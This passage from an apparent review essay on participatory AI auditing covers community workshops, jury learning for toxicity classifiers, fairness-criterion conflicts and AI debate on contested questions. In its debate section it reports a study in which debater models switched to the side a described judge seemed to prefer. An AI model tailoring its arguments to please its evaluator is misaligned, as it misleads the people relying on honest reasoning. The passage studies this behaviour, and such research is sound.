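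The group that examined content moderation spent much of its attention on how categories are defined, which an ordinary accuracy test takes as given. A model can be perfectly accurate at removing "sexually explicit" images under a definition that treats drag performers as explicit. The participants asked who wrote the definition and whose norms it encodes. Another group, discussing mental health chatbots for queer youth, worried about poor advice in a crisis and weak privacy, but recognised that a chatbot might be worth those harms to someone who has no affirming therapist or would be in danger for seeing one. People from the same community can therefore weigh the same harm differently depending on their circumstances.

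The workshop is weak evidence that the method finds more than an ordinary audit would. Nobody ran an ordinary audit for comparison, and the participants all had technical backgrounds in AI. They also worked from the same questions, which may explain why their findings were similar. Pranav and colleagues call it a proof of concept. A better test would be to give the same systems to community members and professional auditors, then have a third group investigate the harms that only one of the first two groups reported.

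A deeper objection is that more than one group can be affected. Wrong flags harm defendants and missed reoffenders harm future victims, so each group could fairly claim the right to choose the criterion. *Who Audits the Auditors?* avoids part of this difficulty by recommending that the people at risk be involved, without giving them the final decision. But someone still has to decide when these groups disagree.

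Suresh, Gray and Tseng (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model meant for every use, because there are too many communities and uses. They propose participation at two narrower levels. Stakeholders in a field such as clinical care or finance would develop shared norms and technical infrastructure, and the people affected by a particular application would shape how it uses the model. Job applicants could then influence the fairness criterion for AI hiring assistants without agreeing on one for every chatbot.

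Letting each field or company choose its own standard helps fairness audits more than it helps safety evaluations. A hospital and a bank can adopt different fairness criteria because their decisions mostly affect different people. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the victims may live anywhere, and no single field or company can accept that risk on their behalf.

### Panels that keep the disagreement

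Gordon and colleagues note that a trained classifier already has a hidden panel, the people who labelled its data. In the toxicity dataset they used, that panel was 74% White. Jury learning makes the panel explicit. The system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. Whoever runs it then specifies a jury, such as twelve people divided evenly between men and women, and the system draws matching annotators and predicts their votes. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports a middle result, so one unusual jury doesn't decide the outcome.

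The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse the choices of 16. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the hidden panel, and changed 13.6% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. Two annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest, so the choice of panel matters most when people disagree about the answer.

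Gordon and colleagues describe this as a form of procedural justice, meaning they defend how the system reaches a decision and don't guarantee a fair result. The obvious objection is that whoever picks the jury now holds the authority. A company could exclude a group on purpose or choose racist jurors by accident. Gordon and colleagues reply that organisations should publish their juries and let stakeholders challenge them, much as lawyers in US courts can challenge the removal of jurors on impermissible grounds. This leaves open who would rule on a challenge, but publishing juries makes the choice of jurors visible, which majority labelling doesn't.

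A company might also blame the jury for an unpopular decision. Gordon and colleagues accept that risk and hold that the organisation using the classifier remains responsible. They also acknowledge that the jurors are predictions and can misrepresent the people they stand for. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with 41% less average error than an ordinary classifier, but the remaining error could be largest for small minorities. They recommend measuring it separately for each group and having members of those groups audit the result. GPT-4o's poor imitations of the COVID-19 judges are another reason for caution about simulated people.

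Juries also don't resolve the conflict between fairness criteria. A jury rules on one comment or one defendant at a time, while equal precision and equal error rates are properties of thousands of rulings taken together. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers any method of assigning risk scores, so even a perfectly representative jury's rulings would together violate at least one criterion. Someone would have to look at the totals and decide whether that is acceptable.

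### AI debates on questions without a key

Two groups of researchers have tested AI debate on questions with no agreed answer, but neither used human judges. Their results may not carry over to people, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found differences between human and AI judges on questions with answer keys.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, put 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions to four models. They kept the 145 on which rewording the question changed no model's view. Before some of the debates, they described the judge to a model as someone likely to hold the opposite view and let the model choose its side. The models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed to prefer, but rarely did so when the researchers left out the description. If debaters could choose their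 sides in a hiring audit, a reviewer known to distrust career breaks might hear fewer arguments against that distrust. Assigning the sides would prevent this.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective. It mostly reached the same verdict on a question regardless of which models argued, with agreement of about 85% across repeated debates and 78% across consultancies. When the debaters took turns, it favoured the one who spoke second in five of the six pairings of models. Debaters won more often when defending their own earlier view, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' views, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations without an answer key.

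In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise questions with no agreed answer. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models first answered the questions directly and could call a question debatable. They then judged debates on the same questions and could declare a tie. On controversial public questions, the share of neutral verdicts was 35 to 75 percentage points lower after a debate than when the same model answered directly.

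The share of debates that ended in a tie depended far more on the judge than on the debaters. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, 8% to 11% of debates were ties, whichever of the five models argued. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, 62% to 65% were. An office that used one of these models to choose a fairness criterion would in effect choose the criterion when it chose the model. The debate would produce reasons for the choice, which might make it look better justified than it was.

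A debate format for such questions would need to allow an outcome in which both sides agree on the facts and the judge passes the remaining choice to whoever is entitled to make it. Radharapu and colleagues found in early trials that models seldom took a neutral position unless the prompt offered one, so the prompt has to include that option. They also caution that neutrality isn't always the right response. Countries have different laws on alcohol, and a developer may want its model to follow the law where it operates. A court using the test on groups A and B can't stay neutral either, because any threshold it sets will favour some criteria over others.
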